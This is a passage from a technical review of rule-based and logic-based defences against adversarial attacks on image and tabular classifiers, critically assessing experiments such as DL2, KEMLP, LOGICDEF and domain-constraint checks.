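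They attribute the low clean accuracy to strong adversarial signals that distort the network's representation of clean images. But the network with rules was also trained on the same kind of attacked images, and it kept 98.5% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the robust models that Bunzel examined lost 7.59 points of clean accuracy on average, while these baselines lost more than 90. The network may have learned to read the label from the perturbation, which the training attack computes using the true label. Another possible cause is a difference in how the code prepares clean and attacked images. Either way, something went wrong in these training runs, so replacing 38.65% with 4.5% would make the rules look even better only by comparing them with a failed baseline. A PGD-trained network that works properly might match 56.00% without any rules.

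The FGSM rows allow a fairer comparison because the networks there classify clean images well. With both kinds of images in training, the rules raised accuracy by 16.4 points under FGSM and by 8.6 points under PGD, the stronger attack. This is the best evidence in the paper that the rules help, but the results have no error bars, and the network with rules was also trained on attribute labels that the baseline never had.

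The strength of the PGD attack is also unclear, because the paper gives no number of steps, no AutoAttack result and no attack on the attribute heads. Another of its experiments suggests that the attacks were weak. To compare NeuroShield with transformers from earlier work, Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues trained a version with FGSM at a budget of 0.5, and report 74.00% accuracy under FGSM and 25.00% under PGD. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with this budget can turn every image into the same grey rectangle, because no value is further than 0.5 from mid-grey. A classifier gives that rectangle a single label, so its true adversarial accuracy can't exceed the share of the most common class, which is far below 25% in GTSRB. If they tested at the training budget, as the comparison implies, both attacks missed many adversarial examples. If they tested at a smaller one, the 49-point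 gap between FGSM and PGD would still suggest catastrophic overfitting.

The comparison with the transformers is no more informative, because the attack budgets differ. The best transformer scored 59.4% under PGD in an evaluation with budgets of up to 1, while NeuroShield scored 56.00% with a budget of 8/255.

### Training on images that break the rules

NeuroShield's training attack targets the label, and the rule only adds a penalty afterwards. Dankworth and colleagues instead used their rule-violating images for adversarial training. An earlier version of the work, *Attack logics, not outputs* (2025), hypothesized that a well-trained network should rarely break the rules, so each violation would be especially informative for retraining.

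The 2026 experiments include a working PGD baseline, which NeuroShield lacks. Dankworth and colleagues retrained each network on equal numbers of clean images and images attacked with ordinary PGD, the rule-violating attack or the rule-satisfying control. The table gives the F1 scores on GTSRB images attacked with ordinary PGD. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

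| Network | No retraining | Retrained on PGD images | Retrained on rule-violating images | Retrained on rule-satisfying images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.057 | 0.906 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| M3 | 0.114 | 0.935 | 0.788 | 0.849 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.003 | 0.667 | 0.664 | 0.609 |
| VGG-16 | 0.000 | 0.943 | 0.938 | 0.909 |
| Vision transformer | 0.000 | 0.866 | 0.689 | 0.637 |
| Average | 0.035 | 0.863 | 0.780 | 0.765 |

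Plain PGD retraining did best on all five networks. Retraining on rule-violating images also improved robustness substantially, but the control images, which push the rules in the wrong direction, gave 98% as much improvement on average. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from training on perturbed images of some kind rather than from the logic.

A theorem in the same paper may help explain why the rule-violating images did worse than PGD. An attack on "octagonal and red implies stop" succeeds only if the network still detects an octagon and red but no longer predicts "stop". These cases are a subset of all the ways to make the network miss a stop sign. Dankworth and colleagues present the smaller search space as an advantage, but it leaves a gap in a defence because it excludes mistakes that are consistent with the rule, in which the network fails to detect the octagon and also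 fails to predict "stop".

The F1 scores probably overstate the robustness of every retrained network. On MNIST, at the same budget of 0.3, the PGD-retrained LeNet-5 scores 0.997 on both clean and attacked images. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues cite a figure of up to 89% for the original PGD adversarial training on MNIST. The attack doesn't lower the retrained network's score, most likely because the perturbations were computed for the original network and then reused. A white-box attacker would compute new perturbations for the retrained network.

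The rules helped slightly more against a misleading clue. Dankworth and colleagues made a version of GTSRB with a small coloured rectangle in each image, using a different colour for each class. An ordinary vision transformer trained on these images scored 0.132 on the original data. Retraining raised this to 0.926 with PGD images and to 0.939 with rule-violating ones, while the control gave 0.925. This fits the results of Ross and colleagues with grey patches, although here ordinary PGD images produced most of the improvement.

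They also tried the method on a language model fine-tuned to detect vulnerabilities in program code. Retraining on rule-based attacks raised its F1 score on unmodified code from 0.569 to 0.587, while retraining on standard attacks lowered it to 0.423. The differences between runs were large, and these scores don't measure robustness to attacks.

### Searching for violations with the rule's own loss

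DL2 puts the search for violations inside the training loop. For each image, PGD looks within the perturbation budget for a point that breaks the constraint, and the optimiser then reduces the loss at that point. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, write the general objective as

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\lambda\,L_{\text{class}}(x,y) + (1-\lambda)\max_{x'\in R}\,L_{\text{rule}}(x,x',y)\Big].$$

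The region $R$ can be the usual perturbation budget around an image, or a box with separate limits for each input. The box suits sensor readings better than pixels. If the rule only requires the true class to keep a high probability throughout $R$, the second term is adversarial training written in logical notation, and any gain from it does not come from knowledge about shapes such as octagons.

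DL2 improved on ordinary training far more when the constraint covered perturbed images than when it covered only images in the dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes and shoes, Fischer and colleagues first required similar images in the dataset to receive similar outputs. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) points out that an ordinary network already satisfied this constraint in 94.5% of cases, and DL2 raised the figure only to 98.36%. Fischer and colleagues also required the true class to keep a high probability under every perturbation within the budget. The ordinary network satisfied this second constraint in 0.00% of cases, and the network trained with DL2 satisfied it in 99.91%.

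On CIFAR-10, DL2 satisfied the same requirement for 99.95% of images, with a clean accuracy of 92.18%. The 99.95% measures how often the constraint holds, so it isn't comparable with the 73.71% robust accuracy at the top of RobustBench. The constraint also applies to the unaltered image, which lies within the budget. If both DL2 figures refer to the same images, at least 7.7% of them satisfy the constraint even though the network misclassifies them. Either the required probability was low enough to allow mistakes, or PGD failed to find some violations. Fischer and colleagues compared DL2 only with ordinary training.

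Another DL2 constraint uses knowledge about objects by requiring the score for "truck" to be higher than the score for "dog" when the picture shows a car. Training with DL2 raised the share of images that satisfied this constraint under attack from 50.47% to 99.42%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.89% to 88.99%. The constraint makes mistakes less absurd, but an attacker can still make the classifier label a car as a truck.

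In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) tested several logics much more strictly. They attacked each network with AutoPGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack. They also ran Marabou, a verification program that proves no violation exists within the budget, finds one, or stops after 30 seconds without an answer. The table gives their MNIST results at a budget of 0.2 for the rule that the true class must have the highest score.

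| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoPGD found no violation | Marabou proved there is none | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| Gödel fuzzy logic | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Product fuzzy logic | 97.6% | 94.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Quantitative Linear Logic | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

The networks that looked most robust under attack had almost no robustness. For the network trained with Gödel logic, AutoPGD found violations for about 5% of images, but Marabou found them for more than 99%.

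The likely cause is the flat region in the loss. The attack follows the loss of the logic under test, and the gradient of a fuzzy implication vanishes once the network satisfies the rule. An attack that starts from a correctly classified image therefore has no direction to follow. This gradient masking also harms training, because the inner search can't supply the violations that the network should learn from. NeuroShield's soft implication has the same kind of flat region, so testing its consistency by attacking the rule's own loss could make the network look more consistent than it is. An attack should instead target the class and attribute scores directly.

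Quantitative Linear Logic avoids flat regions. Lower values mean "more true", and the loss continues below zero after the network has satisfied the rule. "And" becomes a smooth version of the maximum,

$$a \cap^p b = \frac1p\log\big(e^{pa}+e^{pb}\big),$$

whose gradient concentrates on whichever part of the rule the network violates most but never ignores the other part completely. As $p$ grows, the formula approaches the ordinary maximum. The network trained with this logic scored lower under AutoPGD than the fuzzy ones, yet Marabou could prove the rule for 46.0% of images. This figure varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 23.2 points, and the networks and datasets were small.

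Flinkow, Capucci and their co-authors also tested a rule about kinds of objects on Fashion-MNIST. For a clothing item, the true class must score higher than every footwear class, and for footwear, it must score higher than every clothing class. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, Marabou proved this for 19.0% of images with ordinary training, 31.0% with DL2 and 87.2% with Quantitative Linear Logic. That last method lowered clean accuracy from 87.4% to 85.2%. Unlike NeuroShield's joint loss, this rule refers to the true label, so a network can't satisfy it by misclassifying a coat as a shoe and detecting a sole. An attacker may still make the network classify the coat as a shirt, because the rule doesn't compare clothing classes with each other.

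The baseline network in these experiments had no adversarial training, while the network for each logic was trained on the violations that its attack found. The networks for the different logics shared the same training procedure, so the differences between their results show that the choice of loss matters. It is still unknown how a network trained on ordinary PGD images would do when verified with Marabou.

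## Rules that check or correct predictions

A network trained with a logical loss can still make predictions that break the rule. Some researchers also apply the rule to the network's predictions and reject or correct those that violate it. An attacker who knows about this check then has to find an input that the network misclassifies and that still passes the check.

### Refusing inconsistent labels

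Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, built a check for classifiers that can give one picture several labels, such as "albatross", "bird" and "flies". The check takes the scores for all labels and either accepts the prediction or refuses it. Its rules describe which labels go together. Fuzzy logic turns the rule "if $v$ and $z$, then $u$" into the penalty

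$$\hat\varphi(x) = f_v(x)\,f_z(x)\,\big(1-f_u(x)\big),$$

where each $f$ is a score between 0 and 1. For "stop implies octagon" the penalty is $p_s(1-p_o)$, the same chance of a violation that appears in the semantic loss of Xu and colleagues. With a confidence of 0.9 in "stop" and 0.3 in "octagon", it comes to 0.63. The check adds up the penalties of all the rules, with weights $\mu_h$, and refuses the image if

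$$\varphi(x) = \sum_h \mu_h\,\hat\varphi_h(x) > \tau .$$

A network could satisfy every implication by predicting no labels, so Melacci and colleagues added a rule, at ten times the usual weight, that pushes it to predict one of the main classes. They also trained some of their networks with $\varphi$ in the loss, but the check doesn't require this.

They set the threshold $\tau$ on clean validation images and allowed the check to refuse about 10% of them. All of these refusals are false alarms. On clean test images, a refusal counts as a mistake. On attacked images it counts as a correct answer, whatever the network predicted. This second convention is generous. Suppose a network classifies a share $a$ of attacked images correctly, and a check refuses a share $r$ of all images at random. The score then rises to

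$$a + r\,(1-a),$$

so a network with no robustness at all would score 10% with a check that simply refuses every tenth image. A check that refused everything would score 100%. Accuracy under attack therefore means little without the rate of false alarms, and Melacci and colleagues do plot the two against each other for one dataset. Nor is a refusal always harmless. An attacker who wants a car to ignore a stop sign may be just as happy if the car refuses to read it.

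The experiments tested the method on three image datasets. ANIMALS has 33 labels, seven of them species, with rules such as "if it flies and lays eggs, it is a bird". PASCAL-Part has 20 kinds of object and 44 parts, with rules about which parts belong to which object. For CIFAR-100, the rules only connect each of the 100 classes to one of 20 broader categories.

Their two attackers differ in whether they know the rules. The black-box attacker knows the network's architecture and trains a substitute on similar data, but is unaware of the check. The white-box attacker knows everything and includes the rules in the attack. Leaving out a cap on the scores, this attacker solves

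$$\min_{x'}\;\big[\,l_{\text{true}}(x') - l_{\text{wrong}}(x') + \alpha\,\varphi(x')\,\big], \qquad \|x'-x\|_2 < \varepsilon ,$$

where $l_{\text{true}}$ is the raw score of the weakest true label and $l_{\text{wrong}}$ that of the strongest wrong one. With $\alpha = 0$, the formula gives the black-box attack, which lowers the true label and raises the wrong one without regard to the rules.

The check clearly improved results on all three datasets against the black-box attacker. It also helped against the white-box attacker, but far less, and accuracy was much lower. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Sotgiu, 2023), a doctoral thesis by one of Melacci's co-authors, traces individual attacks step by step. In one example, the black-box attack causes an albatross to be classified as an ostrich, but the penalty stays above the threshold,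 so the check rejects the image. The white-box attack first causes the same misclassification, then lowers the penalty until the image passes the check.

Melacci and colleagues argue that attackers will often not know the rules. This may be true of specialist knowledge in a factory or a hospital, but it is less convincing for their own examples, because anyone can guess that a motorbike has wheels and a zebra has stripes. Some of their perturbation budgets are also small. The largest ℓ2 budget in their CIFAR-100 tests is 0.2, while 0.5 is usual for CIFAR-10 images, which are the same size.

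The check can fail even when the attacker ignores it. On CIFAR-100, many attacked images received both a wrong class and the broader category that class belongs to, so they broke no rule. NeuroShield's joint loss also permits this kind of consistent mistake. Melacci and colleagues call labels "strongly paired" when the network satisfies the rules about as well around the training data as on it, which leaves the check with nothing to detect. Training a network to obey the rules can therefore make the check less useful. On PASCAL-Part, the check did work better with networks trained without the rules, which Melacci and colleagues attribute to false positives, since small object parts are hard to recognise.

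More detailed rules helped against the black-box attacker on ANIMALS. The check improved accuracy even with all the rules about mammals and birds removed, and accuracy rose further as those rules were put back. There was no clear trend against the white-box attacker. Wrong rules did limited damage to the check, because $\varphi$ adds up many rules and the correct ones partly compensate.

Melacci and colleagues compared their rule-based check with neural rejection, which uses no rules about animals or objects and refuses an image if the network's internal representation of it is far from those of the training images. The comparison helps separate the benefit of the rules from the benefit of refusing unusual inputs in general. They tested both checks with attacks from AutoAttack as well as their own. On networks trained without rules, the two checks performed about equally well on average.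 In most cases, at least one network trained with the rules and protected by the rule-based check did better than an ordinary network with neural rejection. The rules seem to add some protection beyond general rejection, but mostly when they are also used in training.

*Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2022) presents a stronger attack on checks that use a hierarchy of labels. If an attack removes the label "bicycle" but leaves "vehicle" and "wheeled vehicle" with no label beneath them, a program can detect the contradiction. The stronger attack first finds the smallest set of related labels that must change together, then uses PGD to change them while holding the others fixed. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.004, about one brightness step, consistency checks caught up to 95% of the simpler attacks and none of the consistent ones,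 which almost always succeeded. The networks had no other defence, so changing two or three labels was hardly harder than changing one.

### Objects that do not fit the scene

An attacker has only a few labels to fake for a single object, but a whole scene offers more evidence, much of it outside the attacked region. *LOGICDEF* (Yang, Kerce and Fekri, 2022) gives the example of a train that a classifier mistakes for a cat because of an adversarial patch. The object still has doors and windows and stands on tracks, which is evidence against the label "cat". AmI, a 2018 detector for attacks on face recognition, used human-readable attributes in a similar way, but LOGICDEF learns its rules from the relations between objects.

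These relations form a scene graph, in which every object is a node and every relation, such as "has" or "on", is a link between two nodes. A program searches the graphs of the training images for patterns that predict an object's class and writes them as rules, for example

$$\text{Train}(X) \leftarrow \text{Has}(X,Y) \wedge \text{Door}(Y) \wedge \text{On}(X,Z) \wedge \text{Tracks}(Z).$$

Each rule $R_j$ has a confidence $\lambda_j$, the share of cases in which its conclusion was right. Yang and colleagues also took 297 rules from ConceptNet, a public collection of everyday knowledge. At test time, the input is the attacked image with a box around each object. The output is a corrected set of class probabilities, and the user can see which rules led to the correction:

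$$p_{\text{new}}(c\mid x) \;\propto\; f_c(x)\,\exp\Big(\pi \sum_{j:\,R_j \text{ predicts } c} \lambda_j R_j(x)\Big).$$

Here $R_j(x)$ is 1 if the rule's condition holds and 0 otherwise. The constant $\pi$ sets the weight of the rules relative to the classifier, and Yang and colleagues use a value of 20. A single satisfied rule with a confidence of 0.9 multiplies the probability of its class by $e^{18}$, or about 66 million, so the rules almost always determine the prediction when they apply. The network still has some influence through a filter, which keeps only the 15 classes whose training examples are closest to the attacked object in the network's internal representation. Without such a filter, the rules would often confuse classes like "plane" and "bird", since both have wings and a tail.

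LOGICDEF was tested on 150 classes from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with labelled objects and relations. The attacker placed a patch over up to 20% of one object's region and optimised the patch against the object classifier. The table shows accuracy under this attack.

| Defence | Relations found by a network | Relations labelled by people |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet rules | 29.5% | 31.3% |
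| Rules learned from scene graphs | 31.4% | 33.6% |
| Both sets of rules | 31.6% | 34.9% |

An adversarially trained classifier reached 15.2% accuracy under the same attack. The ordinary classifier reached 36.1% on clean images, so Yang and colleagues report that LOGICDEF keeps 97% of the accuracy obtainable without an attack. However, the rules also provide information that the classifier lacks. For buildings, accuracy under attack with both sets of rules is 80.4%, well above the clean accuracy of 63.9%. The rules would probably raise clean accuracy too, so comparing LOGICDEF on attacked and clean images would be a fairer measure of robustness.

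The attacker in this experiment did not target the rules. The boxes around the objects were correct in all tests, and the relations were also correct in the column with the better results. Yang and colleagues explicitly treat the scene graph as background that the patch may disturb but is not designed to change. The network that finds the relations received the patched image, and the small loss in accuracy suggests that a patch aimed at the classifier does little damage to the rest of the scene. The results don't show what happens when an attacker targets the relations or pushes "train" out of the 15 classes that pass the filter. An attacker with access to the digital image can also alter the tracks, which a person sticking a patch on a real train may be unable to do.

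### KEMLP

Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, use rules to combine several models. The pipeline, KEMLP, has a main classifier for road signs and auxiliary models that detect attributes such as shape, colour and content. Its inputs are the answers of all these models, and its output is the probability of each class. For a single class, such as "stop", it uses two kinds of rule:

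- A permissive rule says that an attribute is sufficient for the class, as in "if the sign reads STOP, it is a stop sign".
- A preventive rule says that an attribute is necessary, as in "if it is a stop sign, it is an octagon".

A factor graph joins the models. This is a probability model made of weighted terms, one for each rule and one for the main classifier, and each term rewards answers that agree with it. Let $o$ be the final answer, $s_*$ the main model's answer, and $s_i$ and $s_j$ the answers of the permissive and preventive models, all either 0 or 1. Then

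$$P(o) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(b_o + w_*\mathbb 1[o=s_*] + \sum_i w_i \mathbb 1[s_i \Rightarrow o] + \sum_j w_j \mathbb 1[o \Rightarrow s_j]\Big).$$

Taking the ratio of the two possible answers makes the inference easier to follow:

$$\log\frac{P(o=1)}{P(o=0)} = b + w_*(2s_*-1) + \sum_i w_i s_i - \sum_j w_j(1-s_j),$$

with $b = b_1 - b_0$. The main model votes for or against the class. A permissive model can only vote for it, and stays neutral if it doesn't detect its attribute. A preventive model can only vote against it, when its attribute is missing.

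For example, the main model could have a weight of 2 and each auxiliary model a weight of 1.5, with $b=0$. The preventive models detect an octagon and a red fill, and the permissive one detects the lettering. An attacker makes the main model mistake a speed-limit sign for a stop sign. The sum is $2 - 1.5 - 1.5 = -1$, so the probability of "stop" is 27% and the rules correct the mistake. If the attack also makes the octagon detector wrongly detect an octagon, the sum is $+0.5$, the probability rises to 62%, and the rules no longer correct the mistake.

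The opposite attack hides a real stop sign from the main model. The octagon and the red fill are present, so the preventive models contribute nothing. The lettering adds 1.5, but the sum is still $-0.5$, so KEMLP misses the sign. Preventive rules can't recover a class that the main model has missed. In Germany, only stop signs are octagonal, so a designer could add "octagon implies stop" as a permissive rule. With a weight of 1.5, it would raise the sum to $+1$ and the probability to 73%.

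Gürel and colleagues fit the weights to training data by maximum likelihood, assuming a balance $\beta$ between clean and attacked inputs. A model that stays accurate under attack receives a larger weight.

### When more models make the answer safer

The argument for such a pipeline is easiest to see with three equally weighted models that answer a yes-or-no question by majority vote. Suppose an attack makes each model fail with probability $p$, independently of the others. The vote fails if two or three models fail:

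$$P(\text{vote fails}) = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3 .$$

| Failure rate of each model | Vote, if failures are independent | Vote, if all models fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.6% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 90% |

The vote reduces failures only if each model fails less than half the time. A white-box attack usually succeeds nearly 100% of the time against undefended networks, so voting among three of these networks makes the result slightly worse. If all three models fail on the same images, voting changes nothing.

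An attacker can do more damage by making the three models fail in pairs than by making them all fail together, because two failures are enough to win the vote. Suppose models 1 and 2 fail on 15% of the images, models 1 and 3 on a different 15%, and models 2 and 3 on another 15%. Each model then fails on only 30% of the images, but the vote fails on 45%. Redundancy therefore needs components that are already fairly robust and that fail on different inputs.

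Classifiers trained for different tasks may still fail together, because noise added to defeat one concept classifier may affect others even when the concepts are unrelated (*Multi-concept adversarial attacks*, 2021). The same paper studies attacks that target several chosen classifiers at once and leave the rest largely unharmed. An attacker could use this approach to target the attributes that decide the vote.

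Gürel and colleagues prove when KEMLP helps, under the assumption that the models' errors are independent once the true class is known, separately for clean and for attacked inputs. They describe each auxiliary model by two rates. The truth rate $\alpha$ is how often it casts its vote when it should, and the false rate $\eta$ is how often it casts it when it should not. In their simplest case, the main model is always right on clean inputs and always wrong on attacked ones, the two classes are equally common, and there are $n$ permissive and $n$ preventive models with the same rates. The accuracy of KEMLP, averaged over clean and attacked inputs, is then at least

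$$1 - \exp\big(-2n(\alpha-\eta)^2\big).$$

With a truth rate of 80% and a false rate of 30%, five models of each kind guarantee an accuracy of 91.8%. If an attack narrows the gap between the rates to ten percentage points, guaranteeing 95% accuracy requires 150 models of each kind. A road sign doesn't have that many attributes, and even fewer of them fail independently.

A second theorem gives a sufficient condition for KEMLP to beat the main model. In its published simplified form, the condition requires 14 models of each kind if the main model's average accuracy is 50% and the auxiliary rates are again 80% and 30%. KEMLP may well help with fewer, because the condition isn't necessary.

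Both theorems take the distribution of attacked inputs as given and assume that the auxiliary models keep their rates on it, so neither guarantees robustness against the worst attack within a budget. A white-box attacker looks for inputs on which those rates no longer hold and the models make errors together, and the independence assumption is least plausible on such inputs.

A guarantee of that kind would have to come from the components. If a method such as randomized smoothing certifies that no permitted perturbation changes a model's answer, that model's vote is fixed. One can then assume that every uncertified model votes in the worst possible way and check whether the result changes. In the example with weights of 2 and 1.5, a clean stop sign starts with a sum of 3.5. Certificates for all three attribute models aren't enough, because the main model alone can bring the sum down to $-0.5$.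 Certificates for the main model and any one attribute model are enough, because the sum then stays at $+0.5$ or higher. The main model therefore still has to be robust in this example, but the rules allow two of the attribute models to fail.

### KEMLP under several attacks

Gürel and colleagues tested KEMLP on 12 kinds of German road sign from GTSRB. Each cell in the table gives the main model's accuracy alone, then KEMLP's accuracy with that main model. DOA is a defence trained against attacks that cover part of the image. The fog attack adds a fog-like pattern that none of the models had seen in adversarial training.

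| Main model | Clean images | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | ℓ∞, ε = 32/255 | Strong fog attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.38% → 98.28% | 43.13% → 71.76% | 3.63% → 26.13% | 34.18% → 62.83% |
| Adversarially trained at 8/255 | 93.72% → 96.79% | 71.76% → 81.58% | 13.01% → 30.61% | 23.56% → 63.97% |
| Adversarially trained at 16/255 | 84.54% → 94.68% | 71.89% → 85.55% | 19.55% → 32.61% | 19.75% → 64.38% |
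| DOA with 5 × 5 patches | 97.43% → 97.45% | 28.76% → 67.98% | 0.85% → 24.28% | 32.69% → 63.07% |

KEMLP was more accurate than its main model in every attack shown. It also recovered clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, with a gain of ten points in the third row. The largest gains were against stickers on stop signs, where accuracy rose from 5% to 87.5% for the undefended network and from 37.5% to 90% for the one adversarially trained at 8/255. All the sticker results are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test set of about 40 images.

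Gürel and colleagues call the attacks in this table white-box, but the attacker had full access only to the main model. The auxiliary models saw perturbations computed for a different network. The test is therefore fully white-box for the main model alone, but for KEMLP it partly measures whether attacks transfer. At 8/255, KEMLP with an undefended main model has the same accuracy as adversarial training alone, 71.76%. This is not evidence that they are equally robust, because the attacker knew the whole adversarially trained defence but only part of KEMLP.

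The components don't seem to fail entirely independently. In the 32/255 column, KEMLP's accuracy with an undefended main model falls to 26.13%, even though the attack didn't target the shape, colour or content detectors. Attacking all the models together could only lower accuracy further.

KEMLP also did better than the baselines under a black-box attack on the whole pipeline, which used a substitute network trained to imitate KEMLP's predictions. This attack is a fairer test of the rules, but it is still weaker than one that follows the gradients of the main and auxiliary models directly.

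Two details of the comparison favour KEMLP. First, the assumed balance $\beta$ between clean and attacked inputs was 0.4 for stickers, 0.8 for ℓ∞ and fog-like attacks, and 0.2 for ordinary image corruptions such as changes in brightness. Someone running the system wouldn't know which type to expect. This probably matters little, since KEMLP also beat the baselines on 46 attacks with $\beta$ fixed at 0.5. Second, neither of the two main baselines, adversarial training and DOA, adds further models, so some of the gain may come from having more models rather than from the rules. An ablation could test this by keeping the auxiliary models and training an ordinary classifier on their outputs, without specifying which attributes belong to which sign.

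### Rules about valid data

In all these systems, an attacker can try to change the attributes that the rule needs. But with some tabular data, a program can read those attributes directly, without a neural network that an attacker could fool. A network packet's protocol, for example, is stored in a field of the packet. Some combinations of values also can't occur in working traffic, such as TCP flags outside a TCP connection.

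Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, studied how much such constraints hold an attacker back. A check takes a row of data and discards it if it breaks a constraint. Since experts rarely know all the constraints, Sheatsley and colleagues learned them from the data with an algorithm by Leslie Valiant. It starts with every possible constraint and deletes each one that some training row violates. In a simplified example, the training data contain SSH and DNS over TCP, and DNS and NTP over UDP. The algorithm keeps

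$$\big(\text{TCP} \,\vee\, \text{service} \in \{\text{DNS},\text{NTP}\}\big) \;\wedge\; \big(\text{UDP} \,\vee\, \text{service} \in \{\text{SSH},\text{DNS}\}\big),$$

which forbids SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP. For continuous values, such as packet rates, a clustering algorithm first divides the range into intervals.

The algorithm can learn false constraints. If the training data contained no DNS over UDP, the algorithm would forbid that combination too. A check would then discard valid traffic, and a robustness test would rule out an attack a real attacker could carry out. Sheatsley and colleagues reduce this problem by limiting how many values of a feature a constraint may list. They prove that a limit of one value gives the loosest set of constraints, and so the strongest attacker, while the highest limit makes the algorithm memorise the training rows. In the example above, a limit of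 one removes every constraint, so the attacker may combine any service with either protocol.

Sheatsley and colleagues assume an attacker who has white-box access to the classifier and knows the constraints. After an ordinary attack such as PGD, the attacker keeps most of the altered row fixed and allows only the values that satisfy the fewest constraints to change. DPLL, a standard search algorithm for logic problems, then looks for replacement values that make the row valid. It often found none for rows altered by PGD, because PGD changes many features at once. The researchers therefore designed an attack that changes only the most influential feature at each step, which leaves fewer contradictions to fix.

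The attacker must also preserve the purpose of the attack. If a flood of packets meant to overload a server passes as harmless only because its rate has dropped to almost nothing, it no longer overloads the server. Sheatsley and colleagues require each value to stay within the range seen in the original class. This is a sensible proxy, but it may exclude new attacks that work with previously unrecorded values.

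The experiments used two datasets, NSL-KDD, which contains network connections and derives from 1999 data, and a set of phishing websites. Up to 82% of the adversarial examples from standard attacks broke the learned constraints. Those attacks ignored the constraints, so the figure overstates the protection against attackers who know them and can change their examples to satisfy them. When the attacker had to satisfy the constraints, accuracy rose by up to 34%.

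This second figure may also be too high. If the search finds no valid version of a row within its limits, Sheatsley and colleagues count the row as correctly classified, even though a valid attack may still exist. The search fixes most of the altered values in advance, so it can miss a valid attack that changes a different group of features. Their models also used only 11 features for network traffic and 10 for websites, which leaves the attacker few ways to compensate for a forbidden change.

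Checking inputs against constraints on valid data can rule out many attacks without making the classifier itself more robust. A malicious row that satisfies every constraint still gets through if the classifier labels it harmless.

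## What a rule extracted from a network guarantees

In the checks described above, a person wrote the rules or a program learned them from data. Other methods extract rules from a trained network to describe what it already does. Some of these find rules that the network usually follows, while others prove that the network always follows them. An extracted rule such as "red and octagonal implies stop" guarantees that no attack can change the label of a red octagon only if the method proved the rule.

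### Rules that approximate a network

Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, use the first approach. They look in a hidden layer for neurons that respond more strongly to one class than to the others. Each neuron gets the threshold $t$ with the highest purity:

$$\text{purity}(t) = \frac{\text{inputs of the class with activation} \ge t}{\text{all inputs of the class}} + \frac{\text{other inputs with activation} < t}{\text{all other inputs}} .$$

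A neuron that separates the class perfectly has a purity of 2. The purest neurons become true-or-false statements, such as "neuron 12 is above its threshold". A program records the combinations of these statements that occur in the class's training examples and joins the combinations with "or". A decision tree then shortens the resulting rule. To make the rules readable, a last step looks for what each neuron responds to, for example by masking a word and checking whether the neuron drops below its threshold.

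On four small benchmarks, the rules' fidelity, or the share of inputs on which they agreed with the network, ranged from 90.3% to 92.7%. For a language model that labels the emotion in tweets, the rules had an accuracy of 80.58%, compared with 80.59% for the model. Nearly equal accuracy doesn't guarantee the same predictions, because the rules and the model would disagree on almost 39% of all the tweets if they never made mistakes on the same ones.

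Geng and colleagues also applied the method to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The rules reached 71.27% accuracy, compared with 76.13% for the network. One rule, "nose, ears and legs imply English springer", fits all 892 pictures of that breed. Here "nose" means that a particular neuron's activation exceeds its threshold. A person chose that label, and such labels can be unreliable. Geng and colleagues first say that one neuron in the garbage-truck class responds to the road and nearby buildings, but later say that it responds to the body of the truck.

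High fidelity on ordinary images does not guarantee fidelity on attacked ones, where the rules and the network may disagree completely. Even perfect fidelity on every possible image would not make the rules more robust than the network, because they would make the same mistakes, including on all its adversarial examples. If a rule depends on a "nose" neuron, an attacker can satisfy that part of the rule by pushing the neuron above its threshold without adding a nose to the image.

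### Explanations that fix the prediction

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) takes the second approach. It treats the network as a set of logical constraints, and a solver then proves which feature values are enough for a prediction. Let $v$ be an input that the classifier $f$ assigns to class $c$. A formal explanation, also called an abductive explanation, is a minimal set $X$ of features such that

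$$\text{for every input } x:\quad \big(x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in X\big) \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = c .$$

The features outside $X$ may take any value. "Minimal" means that removing any feature from $X$ breaks the guarantee. $X$ need not be the smallest possible set, and one prediction can have many explanations of different sizes.

Suppose a classifier predicts "stop" when a sign is red and either octagonal or labelled STOP. A sign with all three attributes has two explanations, {red, octagonal} and {red, labelled STOP}. If a sign is red and octagonal, its lettering doesn't affect the prediction. "Red" alone is not an explanation, because the classifier predicts another class for a red sign that is neither octagonal nor labelled STOP.

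Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, pair explanations with counterexamples. A counterexample to "stop" is a minimal set of feature values that forces the classifier to predict something else. The stop-sign classifier has two, {not red} and {neither octagonal nor labelled}. They prove that every explanation contradicts every counterexample on at least one feature. Otherwise, some input would satisfy both, and the classifier would have to give that input two different classes.

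The theorem also gives a way to compute the counterexamples from the explanations. One picks a feature from each explanation, negates the chosen features, and discards any result that contains a smaller one.

| From {red, octagonal} | From {red, labelled} | Negated | Minimal counterexample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | red | not red | Yes |
| red | labelled | not red, not labelled | No, "not red" is enough |
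| octagonal | red | not octagonal, not red | No, "not red" is enough |
| octagonal | labelled | not octagonal, not labelled | Yes |

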